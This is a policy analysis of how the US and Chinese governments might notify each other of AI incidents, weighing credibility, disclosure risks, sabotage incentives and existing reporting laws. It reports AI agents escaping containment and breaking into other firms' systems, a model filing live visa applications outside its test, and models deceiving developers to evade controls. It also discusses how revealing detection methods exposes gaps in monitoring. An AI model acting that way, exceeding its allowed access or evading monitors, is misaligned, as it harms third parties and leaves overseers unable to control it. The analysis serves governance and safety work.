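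| "This is what they did on your systems" | Its own logs | Much, unless the agents altered them |
| "We have stopped them" | Whether the activity ends | Something, though a copy could lie dormant |
| "A faulty test caused it" | The developer's records, if outsiders may examine them | Little without access |
| "Nobody ordered it" | No direct evidence | Very little |
| "No other agents have escaped" | No direct evidence | Very little |

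The statements that matter most for reassurance are the hardest to confirm. Patell and Guest explain why in a related case, in which a rival wants to be sure that no American AI could be used to destroy it. The rival would have to confirm that the systems it knows about are safe and that no others exist. Tools for confirming the safety of known systems are at an early stage, and American companies would want to keep their methods secret. To rule out hidden systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the country. A claim that no officer gave an order is narrower, but the rival would still have to confirm that something did not happen.

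Specific details that a rival can check and finds to be right should still make it somewhat readier to believe the claim about intent. An attacker who invents an accident has to make up a cause that fits everything the victim can see, and may not know how much that is. When the Soviet delegation left out a design flaw in 1986, foreign engineers noticed that the remaining causes did not fully explain the explosion. The effect is weaker if the attacker is a skilled intelligence service that planned its cover story in advance, since it could run a real test with a real mistake in it and let the agents out on purpose.

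### Giving a rival time to defend itself

A warning can be useful even to a government that does not believe the sender's claims about its intent. If Washington told Beijing that an escaped AI agent was using certain stolen credentials, Chinese defenders could cancel them at once, whether or not the agent had escaped by accident.

A ministry may also need very little confidence in such a warning to act on it. Suppose that the disruption from cancelling the credentials would do the ministry 1 unit of harm, and an intrusion would do 50. Cancelling is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 2% chance of being true. In the earlier example, by contrast, the victim had to be 71% confident of peaceful intent before it held back. More disruptive precautions require more trust, because a ministry asked to disconnect a power grid would wonder whether the disruption was the real aim. It should never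 install software that arrived with the warning.

Both governments usually want an escaped agent stopped, so their interests are nearly aligned, and cheap talk (nonbinding messages that can't be verified) works when interests align. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the rivalry and the accusations of AI theft.

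A warning would have to arrive very quickly to protect the first victim. In July the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than a day, and OpenAI's request to cancel the stolen credentials came a week after the break-in ended. A warning sent through ministries, with a translation and an approval at each end, could easily arrive too late for the first victim, though it might still protect the next one.

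Warning a rival helps most when an accident crosses borders, especially if the agent is still active. If an army's agent is probing a rival's radar network, the army can help more by switching it off than by explaining how to block it, but the explanation would matter if the shutdown failed. A contained failure normally gives the rival nothing to defend against, unless the model has found a serious flaw in software that both countries use. OpenAI's staff reported such a flaw to the software's maker in July, and a government could give a rival a similar warning without describing the model that found the flaw. The government's intelligence agencies might object because they could have used the flaw themselves.

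### Showing that the sender catches its failures

A state that reports a near-miss admits that something went wrong, but it also gives evidence that it noticed the problem. This could reassure a rival whose main fear is that the reporting state will lose control of its AI.

American safety regulators already collect reports of this kind from the industries they oversee. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes an event at a nuclear utility involving its secondary containment, which helps keep radioactive material in after a meltdown. The utility had to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission even though nothing suggested that a meltdown would occur. The National Transportation Safety Board also requires reports of some malfunctions that harmed nobody. Unlike a rival government, though, these agencies can send inspectors and punish companies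 that hide incidents.

A near-miss report can be evidence that a laboratory is careful, but its strength depends on how many escapes careful and careless laboratories have. Suppose two laboratories each have 10 escapes a year, and the careful one catches and reports 9 while the careless one catches and reports 3. A rival that began with even odds on which laboratory it was watching, and then saw a report of one escape picked at random, would be 75% confident that it was watching the careful one. If the careless laboratory instead has 30 escapes a year and still catches three in ten, both laboratories report 9. The rival then can't tell them apart by counting reports, even though the careful laboratory has missed 1 escape and the careless one has missed 21.

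A rival can better judge a state's monitoring and reporting by looking at who discovered each failure and how quickly. If the state's notices arrive before victims complain, its monitoring is probably good. If foreign companies keep finding agents that the state never mentioned, it is selectively reporting the easy cases. The agent escape at OpenAI on 20 September gives mixed evidence by this standard, because monitoring caught the agent quickly but the automatic shutdown failed. An honest notice would have had to include both facts, and a Chinese reader could reasonably have found the failed shutdown more important.

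The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Patell and Guest warn that a state's conduct today may be weak evidence of how it would behave with much more powerful AI. The same is true of its safeguards, because a laboratory that contained this year's models has not shown that it can contain next year's, which may be better at avoiding its monitors.

Contained events offer the clearest proof of good control because the safeguards worked, but the rival has no records of its own to check them against. It may suspect that the sender invented a flattering near-miss or left out a worse one. A cross-border accident is easier to confirm, but by then containment has already failed, and the sender can show only that it found and stopped the agent quickly. When an event looks like an attack, the best evidence of control is early notification, because an army that reports its stray agent before the rival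 asks shows that it knows where its agents are.

### Building a habit of honest messages

Two governments that exchange notices regularly can learn things that no single message could prove. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) proves that two parties can sometimes achieve more through a long conversation than through one message, even if false messages carry no direct penalty and only one party has private information. After an AI accident, a long conversation would mean answering follow-up questions, correcting the first account and comparing records over several days.

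Such a conversation needs some common vocabulary. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that rivals could start by agreeing on what an AI incident is, so that their domestic monitoring systems produce comparable information. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing arrangement that would also cover routine exchanges, notification procedures and joint reviews after an incident. They want it in place before a crisis and model it on the two countries' 1998 maritime agreement, despite that agreement's weaknesses.

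Regular reporting also makes silence easier to interpret. If a government has reported every escape of a certain kind for three years, and a foreign company then finds one that the government did not report, the omission stands out. This partly restores the pressure to disclose that Grossman and Milgrom described, at least for events that victims or outside researchers can discover.

A good record is weaker protection against a lie about something important. A state that planned to deceive its rival in a crisis would have good reason to tell the truth about small accidents until then. A hundred accurate notices about minor faults would show the rival that the sender's staff were competent, but a deceiver could have sent the same notices. Models of repeated cheap talk suggest starting with low stakes and raising them gradually when the parties' interests may differ widely. The record is then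 most useful if it includes some notices that were painful to send. It is also tied to the people in charge when it was built. Patell and Guest point out that a state's intentions can change with its leaders, which gives both sides a reason to keep talking after an election or a purge.

The effect of a reassurance also depends on whether it stays private. In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, each side may be normal or permanently hostile, and can make a sacrifice to send a private reassurance. If the sacrifice is too small, hostile senders copy the message, and if it is too large, nobody sends one. Between those extremes, normal states sometimes send a reassurance after an alarming experience, and fewer conflicts start, though those that do last as long as before. Results become much less predictable if messages can leak. A leak can lead to lasting peace if it shows later leaders that reassurance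 worked. If it shows them that reassurance failed, they may distrust every message, and conflicts then last longer.

The United States and China are near the beginning of this process. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued in early September for practical cooperation alongside competition, and found it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue. Because they have so little history, their first few notices would have an outsized effect. If Washington reported that escaped AI agents were fully contained, and a Chinese company found the same agents in its servers a week later, Chinese officials would have reason to doubt the next notice.

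Governments could build a record of honest reporting fastest with cross-border accidents, because the victim can confirm the details. Events that look like attacks would test their honesty harder, but there would be fewer of them. Contained failures are probably more common than either, but a rival could seldom tell whether reports of them were true. A government could send dozens of such reports and earn little trust, while its rival's engineers studied every one.

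## What does a report give away, and could it provoke an attack?

A short notice that an AI system has failed usually gives a rival little it can use, but a full account of the cause and of how the developer noticed the failure gives it a lot. Much of that information is most dangerous before the developer has fixed the fault. The news might also frighten the rival into attacking the AI programme. An open attack looks unlikely, but it would do so much harm that raising its probability by one percentage point could cancel the benefit of sending the notice.

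### What a rival learns from each part of a notice

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model. Over a weekend, agents running on the model escape and break into a Chinese logistics firm. The US government drafts a notice with seven parts: the time, the place, the system, what it did, the cause, how the company found out, and the fix.

The time of the break-in helps the Chinese firm search its own logs and reveals almost nothing about the American company. The times of the escape, the discovery and the shutdown reveal much more, because the gaps between them show how long the agents went undetected and how long staff then took to stop them. In OpenAI's September escape, those gaps were 15 minutes and two and a half hours. Both figures would be useful to a foreign intelligence service planning its own intrusion. They go out of date when the company improves its monitoring,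 but a slow response caused by having few staff at weekends could last for years.

The *place* could be a set of network addresses or a building. The Chinese firm needs the addresses to recognise the agents' traffic, and the company can change them the next day. The firm doesn't need the building's location, but that could help a saboteur by showing which data centre runs the company's most advanced work. Satellites can already find large data centres, so the secret is what each one is used for. The company can't easily move a data centre, so this information could stay useful long after the software fault is gone.

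Naming the system confirms that it exists. If the notice also describes the model's size and training, as OpenAI's August report did in outline, a rival can use the details to estimate how far behind it is and to decide which training methods to try. These details remain useful after the fault is repaired, and lose value only when the company releases the model or other developers catch up.

An account of *what the system did* reveals little after a cross-border break-in, because the victim can find most of it in its own logs. It reveals more after a contained event, when the rival has seen nothing. It may also expose a flaw in software that many other organisations use. Most users are safe soon after the software's maker issues an update, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power grids and water systems can run outdated software for years or decades. Their operators may be unable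 to interrupt service to install an update, or the maker may have gone out of business.

The *cause* matters most to a rival that wants to know whether anyone ordered the break-in. Admitting some causes does little harm. A wrongly configured firewall is embarrassing, but staff can correct it in an hour, and a rival learns nothing from it about building AI. If training had rewarded the agents for using forbidden methods, as OpenAI found in its own case, an honest explanation would have to describe the training. Foreign engineers could then avoid the same mistake, and foreign hackers could look for situations that trigger the same behaviour. The company might need weeks to retrain the model, and if the model's weights were public, it could not recall copies already downloaded.

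*How the company found out* is probably the riskiest part to disclose in full, and the Chinese firm can defend itself without knowing it. It shows what the monitors look for, and therefore what they are likely to miss, which would help a human spy as well as a runaway agent. Companies rebuild their monitoring less often than they fix single faults, so this information can remain useful to an attacker after the fault is fixed. If an American intelligence agency noticed the traffic first, the notice could also expose how that agency watches foreign networks.

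A statement about the repair shows a rival whether the rest of the notice is still useful for an attack. If the company has closed the gap, knowing about it helps an attacker much less. A promise to close it by March tells an attacker to act before then. Reporting a long pause in training also shows how much time the company has lost.

The victim most needs the times, the network addresses and a list of stolen credentials, which are among the details that reveal least about the reporting state. The cause and the method of detection reveal far more, although explaining the cause would best support a claim that the break-in was an accident.

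A rival may already know much of what an official notice would reveal. Hendrycks and colleagues think one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to let a rival spy on the AI projects of most companies. The notice would then give away less, but it could still confirm which of the rival's stolen reports were accurate.

### Enough detail to believe, too little to exploit

Arms control negotiators have faced a similar problem for a century. An agreed limit on weapons would save both sides money, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse to let inspectors in everywhere because inspectors would also see things that would help an enemy win a war. The usual explanation for the lack of agreements is that each state fears the other will cheat. That fear cannot fully explain it, because a state could prove that it was not cheating by giving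 inspectors full access.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might secretly arm and another watches it. For a deal to work, the first state must be open enough that the second would probably catch it cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so open that the second would do better by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal (the security requirement). A deal is therefore possible only if the least openness that satisfies the watcher is still safe for the state being watched. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

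The same test applies to a notice. Suppose openness runs from 0 to 10, Beijing would believe an American account only at level 6 or above, and Washington considers anything above level 4 unsafe to disclose. No notice would satisfy both. If the company repairs the fault and the safe limit rises to 7, a notice at level 6 or 7 would work.

The trade-off is worst when letting a rival check one thing could expose other secrets. In the 1990s the office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had reportedly placed its people in earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, partly because it feared they would help the United States overthrow Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. A government that sends a vague AI notice to protect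 its training methods could similarly give the false impression that it is covering up an attack.

Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces because they would reveal that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. One minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that France would stop trusting the British promise to defend it. A notice about an AI incident can also expose weakness to allies, if it leaks and they rely on the company's models.

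The United States and the Soviet Union worked around the problem in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories, so the two sides settled on narrower inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

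For AI, the neutral technical body suggested earlier could report only whether a developer's records matched the victim's logs. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that an AI inspector could read code on site and give a simple verdict. Coe and Vaynman warn that a third party works only if each side trusts it to be impartial and to keep out the other's spies.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous for more secretive states. During the Cold War, the United States believed its own openness put it at a disadvantage, so it favoured inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted. OpenAI has published far more about its failures than any Chinese developer, so a Chinese notice would probably reveal more new information than an American one with the same headings.

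The comparison with arms control has limits, because a notification agreement doesn't restrict anyone's research and so neither side has to prove compliance. The sender also chooses how much to say each time. If the trade-off is severe, the two governments can still have an agreement, but their messages may contain almost no information. This may be why agreements with little monitoring are easier to reach at some times than others. Vaynman argues in a later book that when domestic politics becomes uncertain, states that had relied on informal understandings sometimes turn to lightly monitored agreements as a hedge.

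### When is a secret worth revealing?

Governments sometimes reveal military secrets on purpose. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) studies military capabilities that depend on an adversary not knowing about its own weakness. For example, a hacking tool may stop working once the enemy fixes the flaw it exploits. Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal such a capability if they could replace it and if the adversary would struggle to respond.

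American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines show why the response matters. In the 1960s the United States could track these submarines well, had few other ways to get warning of a major war, and expected the Soviets to find countermeasures if they learned of the tracking. It therefore kept the ability secret, but a spy ring in the US Navy gave it away. The Soviet navy then kept its submarines near home and armed them with longer-range missiles, and the Americans needed years to recover some of their tracking ability. By the 1980s American officials were willing to discuss the tracking openly. Long explained in the International Security podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021) that this was because they had become confident that the Soviets could not easily build quieter submarines.

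*Invisible Doomsday Machines*, an earlier essay by Green and Long (2017), describes two other cases from the 1980s. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The weaknesses it exploited were probably fairly easy for the Soviets to fix, so the United States had good reason to hide the programme. By contrast, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence messages to show that Moscow was lying. This exposed a useful source, but the Americans had others, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications quickly.

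An AI notice can expose an ability that the rival can then take away. If an escaped model used an unknown flaw in Chinese port software, Beijing could fix the flaw within days of a warning. By Green and Long's reasoning, American intelligence agencies would argue hardest for silence if they had no other way into those ports. Revealing that American AI agents can work together in large groups is different, because Beijing could not remove that ability with a software update, and Washington might even want Beijing to know about it.

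The positions are reversed when the weakness belongs to the sender. A rival that learns of an open gap in an American laboratory gains a secret ability to exploit it, which the laboratory can remove by closing the gap. Details that would be reckless to send before the repair may therefore be nearly harmless afterwards, except for those the repair doesn't change, such as the location of the data centre, the general design of the monitoring and the existence of the model.

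Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a state can reveal what it can do while keeping the technical details secret. Applied to an accident, this would mean reporting that agents escaped and which systems they reached, without explaining how. But a claim without those details is harder to believe. Green and Long illustrate this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which an American general dismisses the Soviet ambassador's description of a doomsday machine as a trick.

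Green and Long also describe how the United States apparently persuaded the Soviets that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about the technology. A notification channel would not work after that kind of deception, because a recipient that finds an invented detail has good reason to doubt every later message. The sender can instead leave out a detail and say that it has done so.

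Neither study deals with accidents. Green and Long explain how a state chooses when to show its strength to influence a long competition, but a government reporting an escaped agent is admitting a failure and did not choose the timing. Their two questions still help sort the contents of a notice, but they can't be used to predict how a frightened government would react to it.

### How could an honest notice alarm a rival?

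A rival's reaction to a notice depends on what it already believed. If Chinese officials thought American companies lost control of an advanced model every month, a notice describing one brief escape could calm them. The same notice could shock officials who thought such escapes were impossible.

A notice may show that the programme is more advanced than the rival knew, or that the developer has less control than the rival assumed. OpenAI's August report showed both. A Chinese analyst who thought large groups of agents were still clumsy would have learned otherwise from it.

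Hendrycks and colleagues treat either discovery as a possible motive for sabotage, and they think a state should expect sabotage if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk. That rival may not be the one the state notified, since a notice meant for Beijing could leak to Moscow, whose leaders might interpret it differently.

They list possible responses in order of escalation. The first is spying on developers' messages and devices. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers quietly make a model worse. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants come next, followed by physical attacks and finally a wider conflict. They consider physical attacks probably unnecessary because less drastic methods would work.

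A detailed notice could make the lower steps easier. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, which makes sabotage harder to detect. If the sender describes how its last run failed, a rival learns what an innocent failure looks like and can imitate it. And if the sender's next run fails by chance a month after the notice, its security staff may suspect that the recipient caused it.

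But Hendrycks and colleagues also want rivals to be able to tell dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services, and they expect inspections and other forms of openness to make sabotage less likely. They think rumours alone could alarm a rival, for example that a state was putting its data centres beyond reach of attack, so secrecy would not remove the danger. By their argument, a notice could either lead a rival to attack a project or persuade it to leave the project alone.

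### Would a rival really respond with sabotage?

One criticism of their theory is that the standoff may not last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a mutual threat of sabotage stays stable only while rivals can see each other's projects clearly and disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold today, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security at the laboratories would also have to keep out criminals and terrorists but not rival states.

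Describing the repair in a notice could provoke an attack. A report of much tighter security may reassure a rival that fears an escape. But if the rival was relying on being able to sabotage the project, the same report shows that its chance is disappearing, and it might act sooner.

Other critics doubt that states would attack at all, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to strike, as the RAND researcher cited earlier pointed out. An incident notice is unlikely to supply one. It gives leaders a dated, official admission that something dangerous has happened, but a single accident rarely shows that a programme is about to give its owner overwhelming power, which is the fear that would best justify risking war.

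In August 2026, OpenAI published an account of its agents' abilities and its own failures, in Chinese as well as English. There is no public sign that any state attacked an American laboratory in response. This suggests that disclosure does not automatically provoke an attack, but the evidence is weak, because covert sabotage might leave no public sign and the agents had not damaged anything Chinese. Disclosure could still raise the risk by one or two percentage points.

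### What happened to countries that reported disease outbreaks

A milder punishment for reporting is much better documented. Countries that report disease outbreaks often lose trade and visitors, even though international rules try to prevent this. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement revised in 2005, countries must report serious outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). In return, other countries agreed, with some exceptions, to follow the WHO's advice on border measures. The WHO has consistently advised against travel bans during major outbreaks.

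Close to a quarter of states went against World Health Organization (WHO) advice by imposing trade or travel barriers during the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak, according to *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017). Worsnop, a political scientist, argues that the WHO's declaration of an emergency can itself provoke barriers, because it draws attention to the danger without creating serious consequences for states that ignore the advice.

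The Covid-19 pandemic followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision*, recorded when each state first restricted its borders. Every state in the agreement had done so by the end of March 2020. The largest numbers acted in the days after the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January and after it described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March. The pattern remained after they allowed for the spread of the virus and media coverage. However, this evidence is about announcements by an international body, not a country's own first report.

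Fear of such losses seems to delay reporting. Data on outbreaks from 1996 to 2014 in *Concealing Disease*, another of Worsnop's studies, indicate that states reported late partly because they were unwilling to report, not only because they were slow to detect the disease. Better detection alone would not end such delays, and the same may be true of AI. A company that installs better monitoring will know about more failures but may be no more willing to disclose them.

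After a meningitis outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated and reportedly watched travellers from affected countries more closely. In 1996 the WHO helped set up a scheme that supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that reported epidemics. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined reports from 54 African countries. After the Saudi rule, the share of countries reporting any meningitis cases fell by about five percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. After the vaccine scheme began, it rose by about six points a year. Reports of measles, to which neither policy applied, showed no comparable changes.

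The countries that stopped reporting mostly had a history of small outbreaks and could plausibly claim to have none. Countries known for large epidemics kept reporting because nobody would have believed they had no outbreaks. An AI failure inside a laboratory is like a small outbreak in that a government can hide it without arousing suspicion.

Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that their meningitis study can't prove causation. When they used measles as the comparison, the fall in reporting after the Saudi rule was smaller and less certain. The rise after 1996 was less sensitive to the choice of comparison, but the WHO also standardised its reporting methods around that time, which probably explains part of the increase.

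A more recent warning came in late 2021, when scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant of Covid-19 and quickly shared its genetic data. *The End of the Beginning* describes how many rich countries immediately banned travel from southern Africa, which hurt the region's tourism. Patients there were also often the last to receive updated vaccines that drew on the shared data. The United Kingdom, the first country to impose a ban, lifted it on 15 December, when Omicron was already the dominant variant in Britain, according to *Omicron*. The ban had failed to keep the variant out, though it may have slowed its arrival.

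Some researchers contrast this with China's conduct in 2002, when it withheld data about SARS, another coronavirus. *Data sharing* points out that China faced severe criticism but no travel bans. But concealment helped China less than this contrast suggests. It may have spared the country formal bans, but people stayed away once they learned of the disease. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during the outbreak.

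Countries closed their borders to keep out a virus rather than to weaken a rival, so these cases are weak evidence about preventive attacks. They are a better guide to how other governments and customers might respond to an AI notice. Foreign ministries could ban a company's models, and hospitals and banks could cancel contracts. The cases also show how weak a promise not to punish can be. If the United States and China agreed not to use incident messages in trade disputes, they would be relying on the kind of promise that every state in the health agreement had broken by March 2020.

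### An illustrative sum

The gains and losses can be put into one calculation. The figures below are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a rival has just found American AI agents in its networks, and there is a 2% chance that the misunderstanding leads to a clash costing the United States 1,000 units. A notice would cut that chance to 0.5%. The gain is:

(0.02 − 0.005) × 1,000 = 15 units

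A notice also harms the state that sends it by revealing information. Suppose the harm is 3 units for a bare notice, 25 for full detail before the repair, and 5 for full detail after it. If notifying adds no risk of attack, the net benefit is 12 units for the bare notice, 10 for full detail after the repair, and −10 for full detail before it.

Now suppose the notice makes a preventive attack slightly more likely, and that such an attack would also cause a loss of 1,000 units. Each additional percentage point of risk reduces the notice's expected value by 10 units.

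| Type of notice | Net value, no added risk of attack | Added risk of 0.5 points | Added risk of 1 point | Added risk of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare notice | +12 | +7 | +2 | −8 |
| Full detail before repair | −10 | −15 | −20 | −30 |
| Full detail after repair | +10 | +5 | 0 | −10 |

The bare notice stops being worthwhile once it adds more than 1.2 percentage points to the risk of a preventive attack, and the late, detailed notice once it adds more than 1 point. An early, detailed notice is a bad choice even if it adds no risk. It would break even only if its openness lowered that risk by a full percentage point, which is possible if the rival fears secrecy most.

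The result depends on the form an attack would take. If the rival is more likely to sabotage a training run than to bomb a data centre, the damage might be 100 units instead of 1,000. The bare notice would then be worth sending as long as it added less than 12 percentage points to the risk of an attack. In that case, the kind of commercial punishment that followed disease reports could matter more than sabotage. If a leak cost American companies 10 units in lost contracts, the bare notice would be worth only 2 units and the late, detailed notice would be worth nothing.

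If a failure stays inside a laboratory, however, the rival has seen nothing. A notice then has almost no risk of a clash to reduce, so the gain of 15 disappears. Even a bare notice results in a net loss of 3 units, unless it builds trust that is useful later or warns the rival about a flaw in its own software.

The table also assumes that all three notices calm the rival equally, which is unlikely. If a bare notice is less convincing and cuts the chance of a clash only to 1%, its gain falls to 10 units and its net value to 7, which makes the late, detailed notice better. But if two-thirds of the danger falls before the company finishes the repair, waiting to send the detailed notice reduces its gain from 15 units to 5, and the harm from the disclosure cancels that gain.

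## What should be reported, by whom, and how fast?

Companies see most AI failures before any government does, so a government can't notify a rival until the company reports the failure, and it can share only what the company has told it. In early December 2026, most rules on reporting AI failures applied only after serious harm and gave companies days or weeks to report. A rival that may have foreign AI agents in its networks needs to hear within hours. The two governments would do best to agree to send a short first notice describing what the agents did, before anyone is sure of the cause, and a fuller account once the developer has fixed the fault.

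### What companies must report at home

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists two such incidents as the materialisation of a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The law calls a risk catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Developers must also report, even if nobody is hurt, when a model deceives them to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

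Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Under the statute, as published on the legal research site CounselStack, the report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it requires the same four items and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, but reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers will have only 72 hours to report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

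The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for signatories. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Signatories must also explain the chain of events and the root cause.

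China's deadlines for cybersecurity incidents are much shorter. Under national measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a fairly serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. The measures grade incidents by disruption, lost data and financial loss, so an AI failure that damages no network may not count. China's rules for AI companies are less specific. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), from an earlier edition of the institute's index, cites a duty on providers of generative AI to inform the authorities "promptly" of illegal content or misuse. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, says that guidelines on AI agents issued in May 2026 name "operational loss of control" as a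 risk and tell developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour. The article mentions no deadline for reporting such behaviour.

No US federal law requires AI companies to report incidents. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately, and it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that the day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

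Congress has moved slowly on AI incident reporting. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a bill introduced on 25 June. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, developers would have seven days to notify the Commerce Department. They could have to report a model that tried to evade controls, gain unauthorised access or resist being switched off (*У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої*, 2026). OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory incident reporting (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). A week later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that one of the 11 bills covered incident reporting and that none had reached the House floor. In mid-November a bipartisan group was still only outlining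 its AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

| Rule | Status, early December 2026 | Main trigger | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
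| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, with California's definition of catastrophic risk | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Serious harm | 2 to 15 days |
| China, cybersecurity incidents | In force | Disruption, data loss or financial loss above set levels | 1 hour or 4 hours |
| US federal government | A White House demand, no statute | "Incidents", with no public definition | "Immediately" |

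The American deadlines suit regulators who want to learn from an accident. OpenAI realised on 20 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the break-in had qualified under every rule and each reporting period had started that day, the deadlines would have been 23 July in New York, 27 July under the House bill and 4 August in California. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly on 21 July, before any of these deadlines.

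### Failures that no diplomat would hear about

A company may never report a failure that stays inside its laboratory and hurts nobody. California's rule on deceptive models could cover some of these failures, but the developer first decides whether the risk has become materially higher. Rules that require a report only after harm have another weakness, which *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* illustrates with the theft of model weights. The developer sees the theft but not what the thieves do afterwards, so by the time anyone confirms serious harm, it may be too late to contain it.

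Some reports would go no further than the official who received them. California may pass an incident report to the federal government, but it doesn't have to. An emergency office in Sacramento could therefore know about an escaped AI agent without the State Department knowing.

Other failures happen to people with no duty to report them. Frontier Security, for example, was testing somebody else's model, Kimi K3, when it went online. California's *SB 53* partly allows for this by letting members of the public report incidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from citizens.

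Reporting laws for companies also don't cover a government's own AI. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American special operations analysts used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN reported this on 18 September, citing four sources, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said they did not know about it. American officials could have told Beijing, but no reporting law required anyone to inform those officials of the case.

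At present, much of the reporting depends on companies volunteering information. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, after a practice copy of the form failed to load. Hoefer notes that Anthropic itself reported this to the government. A less open company might have kept quiet, since nobody was hurt and the department processed none of the forms.

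Washington therefore needs a domestic rule that covers what a system did, whether or not it caused harm, and that sends reports to the office running the incident channel. The House bill comes closest. The two governments needn't wait for a perfect rule before setting up the channel. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, acknowledge that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but want the channel set up now because negotiating it will also take time.

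### Should a notice depend on what a system did or what it can do?

Companies already make some promises based on what a model can do. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government if a model needs stronger protection than its second safety level, according to the Future of Life Institute. A model's abilities are a poor trigger for notices between rival states. New frontier models often have dangerous abilities that earlier ones lacked, so states would send notices at almost every release, and sometimes well before it. These notices would reveal the sender's progress without giving the rival anything useful to do in response.

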